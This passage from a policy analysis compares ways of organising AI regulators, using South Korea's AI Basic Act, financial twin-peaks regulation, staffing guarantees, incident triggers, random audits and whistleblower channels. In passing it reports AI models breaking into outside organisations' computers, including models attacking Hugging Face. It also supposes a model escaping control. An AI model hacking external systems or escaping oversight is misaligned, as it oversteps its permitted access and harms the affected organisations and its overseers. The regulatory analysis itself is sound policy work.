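South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, contains both kinds of rule and makes one ministry responsible for them. A system trained with at least 10^26 operations needs special safety measures, according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026). Companies that offer AI for high-impact uses must explain its results, plan how to protect users, and allow people to intervene. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall under both sets of rules. A company that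 built hiring software on its own very large model would answer to the same ministry for any bias in the software and for the model's wider dangers.

For now the ministry does little enforcement of either. It generally postpones investigations and fines during a grace period of at least one year. The International Trade Administration, an American government agency, reports an exception for cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. The exception favours observed harms. A hiring tool that had discriminated against thousands of people might qualify, but test results suggesting that a model could help with a biological attack probably would not. The EU's calendar currently favours catastrophic risks.

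Even after the grace period, the ministry will start with corrective orders. Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation* reports a maximum fine of 30 million won, roughly $20,000. A fine that size would matter to a small firm but hardly to a developer of very large models. IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes the ministry's aim of an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". South Korea's experience therefore doesn't yet show how well one body balances the two kinds of work.

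### What financial regulators learned from splitting up

Financial regulators have faced this choice for much longer. In 1995 Michael Taylor proposed a "twin peaks" model for Britain, in which one body would keep the financial system stable and another would protect customers. He argued that the two aims could conflict, and that a single body might sacrifice one to the other without anyone outside noticing. Australia adopted the model in 1998.

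Britain instead created a single regulator, the Financial Services Authority, which neglected stability. According to its 2011 report on the failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland, only one of the 61 major topics that the regulator's chief executive reported to its board between January 2006 and July 2007 concerned the financial soundness of banks. Customers were complaining about bad advice and overpriced insurance, while the banks appeared to be thriving. After the crisis began, the government spent about £45 billion on shares in the Royal Bank of Scotland to prevent its collapse.

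In 2013 Britain split financial supervision between two regulators, an arrangement known as twin peaks. Since then, managers at the Prudential Regulation Authority, which checks that banks can survive losses, have not had to fit that work around complaints about insurance. This is the strongest argument for a separate AI body for catastrophic risks. It is less clear how much the split itself improved supervision, because governments also made banks hold far more capital after the 2008 financial crisis.

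The split also has drawbacks. British banks answer to two bodies, and both need lawyers, data systems and people who understand banking. In Australia, both regulators supervised pension funds, and a royal commission found in 2019 that their responsibilities for how funds treated members needed to be clearer. It also recommended legally requiring each regulator to tell the other about suspected breaches in the other's field.

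Two AI bodies would have the same problem with the break-ins, which fall within both their remits. They would also need a way to settle conflicts. A body that protects consumers might want to publish a model's test results, while one that guards against attacks might want to keep them secret. British law handles such conflicts between financial regulators by letting the stability regulator block certain actions by the other if they would threaten the financial system. A similar rule for AI would put catastrophic risks first whenever the two bodies disagreed about such an action.

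Duplication would hurt a small AI office more than financial regulators with thousands of staff. Suppose 12 of the 72 people in the AI Office's compliance and safety teams do work that both kinds of case need, such as management and computing. If each of two new bodies needed its own 12, the staff left for cases would fall from 60 to 48. Under the square-root formulas used earlier, results would fall by about 11%, so the split would be worthwhile only if a better choice of cases more than made up for that loss.

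*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes a cheaper form of separation, in which special rules for the most capable models are added to the ordinary rules for housing, consumer protection and other fields. Existing regulators can then concentrate on what they know best. This works well for the hiring software if the employment regulator has enough staff and the bias doesn't come from the underlying model.

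### A minimum share for each kind of work

A government could also keep one body and guarantee each programme a share of the staff. If the AI Office reserved a quarter of its 72 people for each programme, at least 18 would always work on observed harms and at least 18 on catastrophic risks. Managers could assign the other 36 as they liked.

The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of the cost. In that example, officials divided staff according to how likely they thought a €1 trillion catastrophe was. The table shows the expected harm the office would prevent each year with 71 people on the programme its officials favoured, and with the 54 that the guarantee would allow.

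| Officials' estimate of yearly probability | True probability | No guarantee | With guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | €85 million | €78 million |
| 0.1% | 10% | €184 million | €498 million |
| 10% | 10% | €853 million | €777 million |
| 10% | 0.1% | €18 million | €50 million |

Guaranteeing staff for catastrophic risks costs about €7 million if officials were right to consider a catastrophe unlikely, and saves over €300 million if they were badly wrong. Guaranteeing staff for observed harms costs about €75 million if officials were right to fear a catastrophe and saves about €31 million if they were wrong, so on these figures it is worthwhile only if they are more likely than not to be wrong. The case for this second guarantee would be stronger if observed harms were much larger than the example assumes, which is possible because so many go unrecorded. People who object to putting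 a price on rights have a reason to support it whatever the figures.

The easiest way to cheat on a guarantee is to relabel work. The EU promised to spend at least 20% of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action, and the Commission reported that it had met the target. In 2022 the European Court of Auditors found that the Commission had overstated the spending by at least €72 billion and that the true share was probably about 13%. An AI Office manager could similarly count a break-in case towards either guarantee, or meet one by assigning the least experienced staff to it. Keeping time records that an outside auditor could check would help.

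A fixed share also goes out of date as the risks change. Legislators could make it expire every two or three years unless they renewed it, though this would give each side regular opportunities to lobby for a larger share.

### Triggers that move staff

With a trigger, officials decide in advance which event will move staff from one programme to another. Xavier proposes setting the conditions for stricter controls in advance, and the same approach could work for staffing. AI developers already use triggers for their own work. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model after the model reached a critical threshold for hacking ability.

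Suppose the AI Office had 30 people permanently on observed harms, 30 on catastrophic risks, and a reserve of 12. The reserve would normally work on observed harms, but would move to catastrophic risks for 90 days whenever an AI model broke into an outside organisation's computers. In that time, the 12 people could run about a dozen of the model tests estimated earlier.

In 2026 this rule would have moved the reserve on 21 July, when OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's disclosure at the end of July and the RubyGems news in September would each have restarted the 90 days. The 12 people would have been away from observed harms for nearly five months, until at least 10 December. They might never have returned if all 80 incidents that OpenAI reportedly admitted to had counted.

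A better rule would restart the clock only for a more serious incident or a different kind of incident, and would require a published decision to extend the move. It should also work in the other direction. When Grok produced sexualised images on a huge scale in January, a similar trigger could have moved the reserve to work on deepfakes if it had been assigned elsewhere.

Companies have reasons to avoid setting off a trigger. OpenAI said that its stronger safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". SB 53 lets large developers choose the thresholds for dangerous capabilities in their own plans, so a company could set them too high. It could also test a model less thoroughly as the model approached a threshold. The AI Office would therefore need to run some of the tests itself.

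Triggers based on training compute can also miss new ways to improve models. Caputo warned in 2025 that developers were making models more capable by letting them reason for longer when answering, which training compute does not measure. California partly addresses this problem by requiring its Department of Technology to review SB 53's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. But the department can only recommend changes, so an outdated threshold stays in force until legislators act.

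### Extra credit and random audits

Giving extra credit for hard cases leaves managers free to choose their cases but penalizes them less for choosing slow ones. America's workplace safety agency did this for process safety inspections, with little evidence of success. An AI authority could give more credit for a full model evaluation than for a letter about missing training data. Staff could then exaggerate a case's difficulty, and the credits would become inaccurate whenever better tools made one kind of case easier.

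Agencies that use random audits choose some of their cases by lottery. The American tax authority audits a random sample of returns, including ones that would not otherwise look suspicious, to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. Brazil used a lottery to choose which towns' accounts to audit, and the economists Avis, Ferraz and Finan found that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8%.

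Random audits could help most with harms that produce no complaints. If an authority tested 30 randomly chosen hiring products and found six biased, it could estimate that between about 8% and 39% of all such products were biased. That range is wide, but news reports can't provide even a rough estimate. The audits alone would deter few companies, because with 2,000 products on the market, each would have only a 1.5% chance of being audited. Companies could also prepare a special version if they knew an audit was coming, so inspectors should buy or test the product as an ordinary customer would.

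The AI Office has less use for a lottery in choosing among the ten or so leading model developers, since it can watch all of them. But it could use one to choose which of their claims to check. A company that wanted to hide something could handpick the "random" samples in its Model Report, so the office could ask for the full list of results and draw its own sample.

### Channels for people inside the company

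Whistleblower channels can help with both kinds of harm. In November 2025, the AI Office opened a confidential channel for reports of suspected breaches, and since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

SB 53 has a narrower version, which protects staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates on each report. But these protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A programmer who happened to find evidence that a model had escaped might not qualify, and a company could limit how many people are protected by giving safety duties to only a few.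 California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report that their employer is breaking the law, though it may not help someone who reports a danger that no law yet forbids.
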